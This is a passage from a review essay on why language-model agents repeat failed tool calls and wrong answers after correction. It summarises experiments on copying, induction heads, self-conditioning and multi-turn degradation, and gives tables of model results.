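An agent's plan can also fail for reasons outside its control. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested agents on such failures with 830 questions about databases. The agents searched among 4,450 functions for ones that could supply the answer. Each question had at least two solutions, one using a single function and another combining several others. In one condition, the software disabled the first function the agent tried for the task. The agent received a clear message that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one.

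| Model | Correct with no failures | Correct when a function failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, including the larger ones, which did better overall. These are all old models, and Wang, Hager and colleagues did not fully test any that reason at length before acting.

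Most of these failures were probably not perseveration. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. The agent had given up the old function but could not find a replacement. The same difficulty is one of the rival explanations for why patients repeat an answer. In another 12% to 26% of failed runs, the right function appeared but the agent never used it.

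A simpler version of the test supports this reading. Wang, Hager and colleagues removed the search step and listed the functions in the context. When the list had only three functions, all useful, Qwen 2.5 did almost as well after a failure as without one. Failures hurt its performance more as the researchers added irrelevant functions.

Another version gave the agents only irrelevant functions, so the right response was to stop. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, but Qwen 2.5 generally continued. Qwen's behavior is closer to perseveration, since it could have stopped at any time and the evidence against continuing kept growing.

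### Whether hard problems explain the repeats

A model might fail a problem again just because the problem is too hard for it. In that case it would have failed even without seeing its earlier attempt and the correction.

The difficulty of the problems does not easily explain the results in *Contextual Drag*, because each model attempted the same problems with and without the draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved AIME 2024 problems in about half of its fresh attempts, but in only about a sixth of its attempts with a wrong draft. The extra text does not fully explain the drop either, since correct drafts generally raised accuracy.

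Jiang and colleagues did not include fresh attempts for comparison, but they did check whether three Llama models got stuck on the same questions. Of the 14 AIME questions that at least one model failed, all three failed 5. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model failed, all three failed 2. Few questions were therefore too hard for all three models, but some could have been too hard for one.

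The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never returned to a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. If a question remains unsolved after ten rounds, the solver must have repeated a rejected option or failed to choose an option. Llama-4-Maverick left 3.5% of GPQA questions unsolved when it received explanations, and about 14% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain these failures, because choosing another letter requires no knowledge of science.

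Jiang and colleagues also tried to prevent exact repeats. They had the solver write 25 answers in each round, discarded any it had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, they picked one of those. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the ceiling.

The control in *Hell or High Water* is weaker. The questions were the same with and without failures, but an agent facing a failure had to find a second solution after finding the first, which even a perfectly flexible agent would sometimes fail to do. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reduces this problem by giving each broken tool a working substitute that does the same job under a different name.

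Differences between models also suggest that difficulty is only part of the explanation. On a set of very hard questions, *AlphaDiana* (2026) found repetition in 16% of a Kimi model's failed attempts and 66% of a Qwen model's in the same harness. With another harness, the figures were 24% and 77%. But the models may not have failed the same questions, so this comparison controls for difficulty less well than a fresh attempt does.

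### Evidence from 2026 models

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models similarly, but with visual feedback. The models had to solve 125 interactive puzzles, such as moving a sofa around a corner, by clicking and dragging objects on a web page. After each action, they received a new screenshot. It showed whether the sofa was stuck, but no message explained the mistake.

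People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 32.0% for Kimi K3, the best open-weight model. Ding and colleagues found that the reasoning of open-weight models rarely corrected a wrong belief formed early on, and that the models instead invented evidence to support it.

By contrast, the strongest models mostly failed because they misread the screen, even when it showed the result of their own action. A model that misreads a screenshot hasn't really taken in the correction, so these failures are less like perseveration than failures after reading a clear error message. The results therefore suggest that some 2026 models still perseverate, but they don't show how the best ones would respond to a written correction.

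### Which corrections worked

Labelling a draft as wrong usually raised a model's score, though not always to the level it reached with no draft. The Nemotron and Qwen models did better with the label than without it on nearly every task. The largest gains came on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Nemotron-32B scored 67.3% with no draft, 32.7% with a draft to check, and 80.3% with a draft labelled wrong. Five of the six models did better with the labelled draft than with no draft. One likely reason is that the label rules out one of the answer choices, whereas ruling out one number helps little in an open-ended mathematics problem.

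Explaining the mistake helped more on mathematics than on GPQA. On AIME, Llama-4-Scout's final score was 33.3 percentage points higher with explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and Llama-3.3's was 26.7 points higher. On GPQA, the gains were 13.1 and 6.6 points.

Corrections worked best when the task was to repair an answer that was already mostly usable. In a test from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, researchers added faults to answers. A large model fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Much of the earlier answer is worth keeping in such a task, so a tendency to stay close to it does less harm than in a problem that needs a new approach.

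## Which part of a failure record makes the model repeat itself

A failed tool call normally adds both the text of the call and a message that it failed to the context. The text may make the model more likely to repeat the call, while the message may make it less likely to. In the experiments with wrong drafts, models often did worse than on a fresh attempt, even when the draft was correctly labeled as wrong.

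Gumaan measured the two effects separately in six small models (0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters), so the figures may not hold for current large models.

### Corrective gain

The first part of the study measured the probability each model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment) of a fixed wrong call, without having the model generate any text. A program took the measurement twice, once before the call had appeared in the context and once after the harness had recorded the call and its error message there.

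The corrective gain is how much the record lowers the log-probability of the failed call:

$$G = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{error}}$$

Here $L_{\text{before}}$ is the log-probability of the failed call without the record, and $L_{\text{error}}$ is its log-probability with the record. A negative gain means the record made the failed call more likely.

To split the gain, Gumaan also recorded the same call with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", and measured its log-probability again, written here as $L_{\text{neutral}}$. This gives a copying term and a meaning term:

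$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = L_{\text{neutral}} - L_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = L_{\text{error}} - L_{\text{neutral}}$$

The two terms add up to $-G$. The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context. The meaning term is the effect of replacing the neutral reply with the error message, and it should be negative if the model uses the message to avoid the call.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 nats (natural-log units). The meaning term was 4.00 nats, so the error message also pushed the model towards the failed call. Together, the two terms raised the call's log-probability by 13.91 nats. The meaning term would have had to be −9.91 nats to cancel the copying term.

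A rise of 13.91 nats makes the whole call about a million times as likely, but any exact string of that length is very improbable to begin with, and the increases multiply across its tokens. The rise per token, which is easier to interpret, averaged 1.03 nats across the six models, making each token about 2.8 times as likely ($e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$). Gumaan describes this as a factor of 2.8 in the odds, which is nearly the same when the probability is low.

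### Results for the six models

Gumaan created the incorrect calls by altering correct ones in eight fixed ways, such as leaving out an argument or writing a date in words, so every model faced the same kinds of mistake. If the models' own mistakes had been used, those of the larger models would have been rarer and harder, making the models difficult to compare.

The gain was negative for all six models and on at least 90% of individual items. Log-probability rose by an average of 17.38 nats, and copying accounted for 83% of the rise. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

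| Model | Copying term (nats) | Meaning term (nats) | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

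The last column shows how often the model would have repeated the failed call token for token under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The average was 19%, up from 0% before the attempt, but nearly all of the increase came from the SmolLM2 family. In the other three models, the failed call became much more likely, but greedy decoding would rarely have produced it.

The correct call also became more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed call. But the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one.

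Gumaan repeated the measurement with three of the models on short Python programs, each with one deliberate fault, and used real error messages from the Python interpreter. The rise was again about one nat per token. This time the error message did have a small effect in the right direction. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term was −0.67 nats, but the copying term was 71.02 nats.

Within the SmolLM2 family, larger models had a smaller copying term, while the meaning term barely changed. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore advises against using the line to predict where the effect disappears.

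### Did the models understand the error?

Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in the harness and not in the models' grasp of error messages. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. A model that made good use of the error message would have a large negative meaning term, and none of the six did. Copying was strong, but the models also gave the error message's meaning too little weight to counteract it.

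The meaning term is also an imperfect measure of understanding. An error message often names the tool and the faulty argument, which may make the same call more likely regardless of what the message means. The message is also longer than the neutral reply, although padding the neutral reply to the same length only reduced the average meaning term from 2.84 to 2.43 nats.

In another comparison, Gumaan replaced the error with a message that the same call had succeeded. Five of the six models were on average slightly more likely to repeat the call after the error than after the success message. Both messages give a model good reason not to repeat the call, since success means that step is finished. A model that understood both correctly could therefore show little difference between them, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to read the error.

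### Changes to the record

Gumaan next changed how the record presented the failure and tested SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the failed call, compared with the standard record.

| Change to the record | Effect on repetition (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shortest error message | −0.28 |
| Longest error message, with a hint about the fix | −0.20 |
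| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Failure placed before the earlier successful steps | −0.88 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Description of the failure instead of the call | −16.37 |
| Only the note "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 |

The first three effects are small enough to be due to chance, including the effect of the longest message, even though that message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the error message made results worse on average, but nearly all of that effect came from SmolLM2-135M.

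Removing the call had by far the largest effect. A bare note worked at least as well as a description, so the benefit didn't depend on how Gumaan worded the descriptions. The standard record had raised the log-probability of the failed call by an average of about 19 nats in these two models, and the bare note brought it back roughly to where it had been before the attempt.

In Gumaan's test, most of the effect of the failure record depended on the exact wrong call it contained. To check whether any failure in the context would make any plausible mistake more likely, Gumaan recorded a different wrong call as the one that had failed. The log-probability of the original wrong call was then 13.71 nats lower than with the standard record. The difference probably understates the importance of the exact string, because the two wrong calls had many tokens in common.

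### What happened when the agent chose its own actions

These measurements used mistakes that Gumaan constructed, which none of the models would have made under greedy decoding before seeing them in the context. An agent's own mistakes are different, because something in the task or the model has already led to them once.

Gumaan therefore ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks in the simulated office, with up to six steps per task. A run counted as ending in a loop if the agent used all its steps and repeated an action.

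| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard, plus "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describes the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard, plus a ban on failed strings | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description plus ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Clean restart: deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

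(A later passage in Gumaan's paper states that describing the failure raised task success and that the instruction increased repetition. The paper's own table, used here, shows the opposite in both cases.)

The clean restart produced the most repetition. Deleting the failed call and its error restored the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. The 80% repetition rate is close to the maximum, since an agent that made the same failed call six times would score 83%. The result doesn't apply to restarts in general, because an agent that samples its output might take a different path, and a restart could include the information from the error message.

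During generation, the software enforced the ban by blocking the last token whenever the agent was about to complete a call that had already failed. This reduced repetition sharply but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer to a file. It kept trying to write `str(54.6806)`, which the tool could not parse. With the ban in place, it added pieces of the error message to the same call as an extra argument. This is stuck-in-set perseveration, because the agent changed the call's text but kept the same plan.

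Replacing the failed call with a description didn't eliminate repetition either. When Gumaan combined the description with the ban, the software still had to block failed calls, though at about half as many steps as when the call itself was in the context. The agent was therefore repeating some failed calls without a copy of them in its context. The goal, the tool descriptions and the earlier successful steps were still there and could lead to the same mistake.

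By contrast, with the "do not repeat" instruction the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10, but the fall in repetition could easily be due to chance. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation for the extra successes. Reducing repetition did not help more partly because repetition was not this agent's main problem. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call, such as announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

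These results come from one half-billion-parameter model, tested on 24 tasks with greedy decoding. They show that different remedies act on different causes of repetition, but they are weak evidence about which remedy would work best in a larger agent.

### Induction heads

Copying is a basic skill of language models, and part of the mechanism behind it is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

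This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. The second, the induction head, can then attend to a position that records A, where the token is B, and make the model more likely to output B.

In the scheduling example, suppose the agent has started its second attempt and written `list_events(date='`. The same characters are already in the context, followed by `September`, so an induction head would make the model more likely to write `September` again. The error message may appear only a few tokens after the earlier `September`, but it doesn't affect this matching rule.

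The same copying skill can help the model correct itself when the error message includes the right answer, such as `date='2026-09-19'`. This may be one reason naming an alternative works better than a bare error signal, although Gumaan didn't test a message that contained the complete correct call.

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models, but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models. Some induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, for example when translating. This kind of matching might help a model repeat a failed plan in new words, but nobody tested that on agents in these studies.

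### Repetition that feeds itself

A single copy of a sentence in the context is often enough to make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences in the context of a model with 750 million parameters. After one copy, the probability rose for more than 90% of the tokens, even when the sentence was a string of random words. The probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off.

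Gumaan found a similar pattern. A second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats, and a third added only another 0.70. But in Gumaan's case the models received an error message after every copy of the call, and the messages did not stop the rise.

Xu and colleagues also found that sentences already likely under the model gained probability faster and reached a higher level. This matters for agents because a call the agent generated itself usually had a high probability to begin with.

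Models also have components that suppress copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed one such attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". The head detects that this word is already in the context and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. This suppression accounted for about 77% of the head's effect. But it responds to a word the model is about to copy, not to evidence that an action failed.

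Other work has looked for individual neurons that cause repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some "repetition neurons" amplify the signals from induction heads. But *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that these neurons and induction heads were concentrated in similar layers in Gemma-2B, with no clear match in Pythia or LLaMA.

The same repeated text can also have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two kinds of prompt that made Pythia models produce identical loops: openings of ordinary sentences, and prompts that already contained two copies of the text. The models' confidence in the loop was high from the start after an ordinary opening, but began low and grew with each repeat after the copied text. The models also used partly different attention heads in the two conditions. An overseer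 who sees only the output therefore can't tell whether the model is copying.

### Why telling a model not to do something can fail

A prohibition has to mention what it forbids, which can make the model more likely to produce it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models instructions of the form "do not mention X". The forbidden word was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. A small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for most of the effect. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

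Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how often this explains a broken prohibition. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete 2,500 prompts, such as one about the capital of France, with one word other than the obvious answer. The forbidden word was the model's most likely answer in 25% of prompts. The instruction had raised that word's probability in only 27% of these cases. In another 40%, it had lowered the probability, but not enough. In the rest, it had made little difference.

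The model's original preference mattered more. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In the final layers, the parts that process each position separately pushed towards the forbidden word, while attention pushed weakly against it. In failures, the push towards the word was stronger and the push against it weaker.

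Rana's more common explanation, suppression that is too weak, fits Gumaan's result better than Gumaan's suggestion that "do not repeat" fails because a prohibition has to name the forbidden string. The instruction in Gumaan's study told the agent to change a failed call before trying again, but it didn't name the call, which was elsewhere in the context.

### Loops in reasoning models

Models can also get stuck while reasoning, without outside feedback. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this several times, even though the contradiction was evidence that something was wrong.

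Pipis and colleagues offer another explanation for cases in which a model keeps returning to an easy step, such as restating a fact. Suppose the right next step depends on the problem, and the training examples take it with probability $1-p$ and the easy step with probability $p$. A model that can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is right will give each of them a probability of

$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

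With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step has probability 0.30 and each of the five other steps has probability 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the easy step every time, although the training examples took it only 30% of the time. A patient may similarly repeat an old answer because they can't find a new one. Adding randomness reduces these loops, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right.

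Larger models loop less in some model families but not in others. Pipis and colleagues found that looping fell from 76% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 37% in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks designed to cause loops and found no clear overall relation between size and looping. In one family, looping fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but in Qwen3 it stayed at about 30% from 8 to 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.1 looped in about 5% of cases when it reasoned first.

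Duan and colleagues also found that models often repeated the same ideas in different words before they began to repeat text exactly. In those cases, copying exact text could help keep the loop going but would not explain how it started.

### Four possible causes

These findings point to four causes of repeated errors. The model may copy the failed action, give too little weight to the evidence against it, derive the same mistake again from the task, or follow a strong preference from training.

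Copying most resembles lingering activation, the explanation for why a patient who has just named a pen calls a watch a pen. In patients, the earlier word loses its influence as other responses come in between, but the copy in an agent's context does not fade. Gumaan provides strong evidence for copying in very small models, but the evidence in larger ones is less direct. In *Contextual Drag*, models that saw a wrong draft wrote solutions structured more like that draft, but GPT-5 lost almost no accuracy.

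Underweighting evidence is closer to goal neglect, in which a person can explain an instruction but doesn't act on it. The low learning rates fitted to some models' responses to losses suggest that larger systems have a similar problem. But the open models that Woo and colleagues tested often failed to repeat a call even when the error was temporary and repeating was correct. If these models generally ignored errors and copied the last call, they would have repeated calls more often.

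Deriving the same mistake again has no close clinical counterpart. The nearest is a patient with amnesia who forgets the correction but keeps some tendency to repeat the first guess, whereas a model keeps no trace of its first attempt after a clean restart. The best evidence that agents derive mistakes again comes from these clean restarts and from the calls that Gumaan's ban still had to block.

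A strong preference from training resembles a strong habit, except that patients in card sorting form the habit during the test, while a model has its preference before the conversation begins. Rana found a relation between a word's original probability and whether the model used it after being told not to. This supports the explanation, though only in one model and for single-word answers. The explanation also fits the finding that models were harder to correct when they gave the same answer in nearly every sample.

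Researchers still disagree about the origin of such preferences. Some attribute repetition to repeated text in the training data, and others to copying circuits in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same text. Given two random tokens and no other prompt, Pythia models often got stuck repeating one token, while GPT-Neo models rarely did, so the training text alone didn't determine the outcome. But adding nine tokens of context could change the result, so the finding can't be applied directly to agents.

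The causes can also reinforce each other. A preference from training may produce the first error, and the copy in the context then makes a second one likelier. Researchers could still estimate the contribution of each by changing one part of the context at a time:

| Cause | Change to the context | Result if the cause is important |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Remove the failed call but keep the diagnosis | Repetition falls sharply |
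| Underweighted evidence | Keep the call, but switch between a format error and a temporary outage | The agent repeats the call about equally often after both |
| Deriving the error anew | Start a fresh run with the corrective information, then reword the task | The error survives the fresh run but disappears with the new wording |
| Preference from training | Replace the familiar function or format with an invented one | The error survives rewording but disappears with the invented name |

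Rewording the scheduling agent's task would mean writing the date as 2026-09-19 in the user's request. If the agent then used the right format, its earlier error probably came from how the user had written the date. If it still converted the date into words, a preference from training would be the more likely cause.

Switching between a format error and a temporary outage avoids the problem with Gumaan's success message, because repeating the call is the right response only to the outage.

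Gumaan's measurement takes only a few hundred passes through each model, so researchers could repeat it on large models with public weights. Where the probability of a chosen string isn't available, they could count repeats over many runs instead. Those runs should use the deployed agent's sampling settings, because greedy decoding made the clean restart look especially bad.

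## Whether the failure grows with conversation length

In Gumaan's small models, a second copy of a failed call made another repeat even more likely. An agent that works for hours might become steadily harder to correct, depending on what makes the conversation longer.

Suppose the scheduling agent has taken two hundred steps since the user told it to put the year first. Its context now contains more tokens and probably more mistakes, some of which may be copies of the same mistake. The user's correction is further back, and compaction may have removed it. Most studies of long conversations vary several of these factors at once.

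An agent can fail more often on longer tasks without getting worse at individual steps. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing $t$ steps without an error is $p^t$. At 99% per step, this chance falls below one half after 69 steps. To show that the agent gets worse during a task, researchers have to compare its accuracy on single steps early and late in the task.

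### More tokens

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that is easy at each step. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15, the new total is 25. The list stays in the context, so the model needs no outside knowledge and no plan.

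The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate per turn doesn't explain the result.

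To measure the effect of length alone, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Any loss of accuracy by turn 100 then had to come from the longer context. Smaller models still got worse, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained nearly perfect. But each turn in this task is only a few words long, so the result is weak evidence about contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

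*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes an early case that is now mainly of historical interest. An agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could accept a million. The report calls this observation "anecdotal". A longer history also gave the agent more past actions to copy, so the case can't show that the number of tokens was responsible.

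The rule-change tests give mixed evidence. In the card-sorting study by de Langis and colleagues, accuracy fell over the dialogue in all six models, but errors and rule changes were also accumulating. Ye found that the latest change in which tools worked mattered much more than the number of earlier changes. When agents reached the same final change by two different routes, the share of their later calls that went to the working tools differed by at most 6 percentage points.

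Ye's results are less reassuring when the group that works has never worked before. In some sessions, the working group changed to C after turn 40. In others, it changed back to A first, and to C only after turn 65. The table shows the share of turns on which the agent completed the task after the change to C.

| Model | Move after turn 40 | Move after turn 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 69% |
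| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 68% |

Three of the four models did worse after the later move. The cause could be the 25 extra turns, the extra change, or the longer record of C's tools failing. With 16 sessions per model, chance could also explain some of the difference. Still, these results are a reason not to take Ye's overall finding as proof that length is harmless.

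### More past errors

Sinha and colleagues then put mistakes back into the history. They again replaced the model's earlier answers, but this time made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If $A_1$ is accuracy on the first turn and $A_{100}(r)$ is accuracy on turn 100 when a share $r$ of the earlier answers is wrong, the two effects are

$$\text{loss from length} = A_1 - A_{100}(0)$$

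$$\text{loss from errors} = A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(r)$$

The second loss grew as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors because its context contains its own errors. Unlike the loss from length, it did not shrink in larger models. The three largest models were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse as the history filled with mistakes.

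Self-conditioning differs from perseveration. The right total changes on nearly every turn, so a model that gets it wrong again is usually making a new mistake rather than repeating an old answer. Nobody tells the model that its earlier totals were wrong, either. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is continuing a pattern of wrong answers, just as it continues a pattern when it learns a task from examples in its prompt.

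Sinha and colleagues also looked for something similar in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that repeated or snowballing mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, which is closer to stuck-in-set perseveration. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates depend on judgment, because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong.

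#### Why reasoning helped here but not with wrong drafts

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

Models that were only told to think step by step still self-conditioned. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training made them less inclined to continue whatever is in the context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

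This seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which a wrong draft lowered the scores of models that reasoned at length, including Qwen3 models. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its old totals and recalculate from the words it has received. Cheng and colleagues told models to check the draft, and that request itself caused much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score. A wrong solution also contains a plausible plan to build on, unlike a wrong total. A model that rejects the plan still has to find another, which is much harder in competition mathematics than in addition.

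Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model when it can easily work out the answer from scratch. An agent repairing a large program often can't do this, because most of its earlier work is correct and the next step depends on it. Asking models to check their earlier totals didn't solve the problem even in the running-sum task. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Gemma models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy later fell more sharply.

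### More copies of the same error

Ten different mistakes may affect a model differently from one mistake repeated ten times. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied repeated mistakes. They gave a model a conversation in which it had apparently given the same wrong answer to a question several times, then asked the question again. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the wrong option at random, so it was not necessarily one the model was otherwise likely to choose.

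Three small models answered questions from six benchmarks after one, two, three or five copies of the wrong answer. One copy lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five copies lowered it by 24% to 62%. The decline was nearly steady. Five short answers add very little text, so the number of tokens can't explain the decline.

The models also increasingly chose the same wrong option that was in the context. The table shows the share of wrong answers that matched that option for some of the seven open models that Nam and colleagues tested on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Each question has three wrong options, so a model that picked among them at random would match it a third of the time.

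| Model | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

Models could repeat wrong answers from the context even on questions they normally answered correctly. Their accuracy on a question when the context contained no wrong answers was only weakly related to their accuracy when it did, and this relation generally weakened as the number of copies of the wrong answers increased.

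Larger models also did worse on coding problems when the context contained five wrong attempts, with an average drop of 36% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nam and colleagues chose problems that each model had failed on its first try, so this figure doesn't apply to coding in general.

Open-ended questions show the effect of extra copies more clearly, because no answer has to be wrong. Nam and colleagues asked for 50 replies to each question and counted how many were different. For one set of questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies with no earlier answer in the context, 34 after two copies of one of its replies, and 8 after five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 42 to 39 to 18. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, falling from 48 to 46 with either two or five copies, so the effect varies considerably between models.

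#### No correction in the design

Nam and colleagues deliberately left out corrective feedback. The simulated user never says that an answer is wrong and just asks the question again. Repeating the answer is therefore not perseveration as defined here, because the context contains no new evidence against it. A model might even treat the lack of complaint as a sign that its answer was acceptable.

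The experiment measures the pull towards an old answer before any correction, but it doesn't show how strong that pull remains once the user objects. Gumaan's measurements come closer to showing this because an error message followed each failed call, but they cover only very small models and at most three failures.

#### Training with wrong answers in the context

Nam and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect through training. They put wrong answers into the context during reinforcement learning and rewarded three small models for answering correctly anyway. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions.

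The benefit carried over to some tests outside the training data. With three earlier mistakes in the context, Gemma-2-2B scored 61.8% on questions about social situations, compared with 45.5% after ordinary training. Accuracy after earlier mistakes by the assistant, averaged over models and tasks, was 43% higher than with ordinary training. But Qwen3-4B did not improve on the logical reasoning tests, where earlier mistakes had lowered its accuracy less.

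This training teaches a model to answer as well as it would have without the mistakes, but not necessarily to improve after failing. When the trained models made several real attempts at a problem, they were not reliably better at correcting themselves. Nam and colleagues explain that a model in that situation may also be unable to solve the problem at all.

### A more distant correction

A correction may lose influence as the conversation continues. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) bears on this indirectly, because it studies what happens when important details arrive late. In its experiments, a simulated user revealed complete instructions in pieces, one message at a time.

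In one of their problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user first gives only the target and the rate, a model may answer three hours. The user then mentions the melting, and the correct answer becomes five hours because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The user doesn't point out that the first answer is now wrong.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, including coding, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the text did not itself cause the drop. The simulation accepted a correct answer at any turn, so models in the longer conversations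 often had several chances.

#### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate a drop in aptitude from a rise in unreliability. They measured aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, which is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

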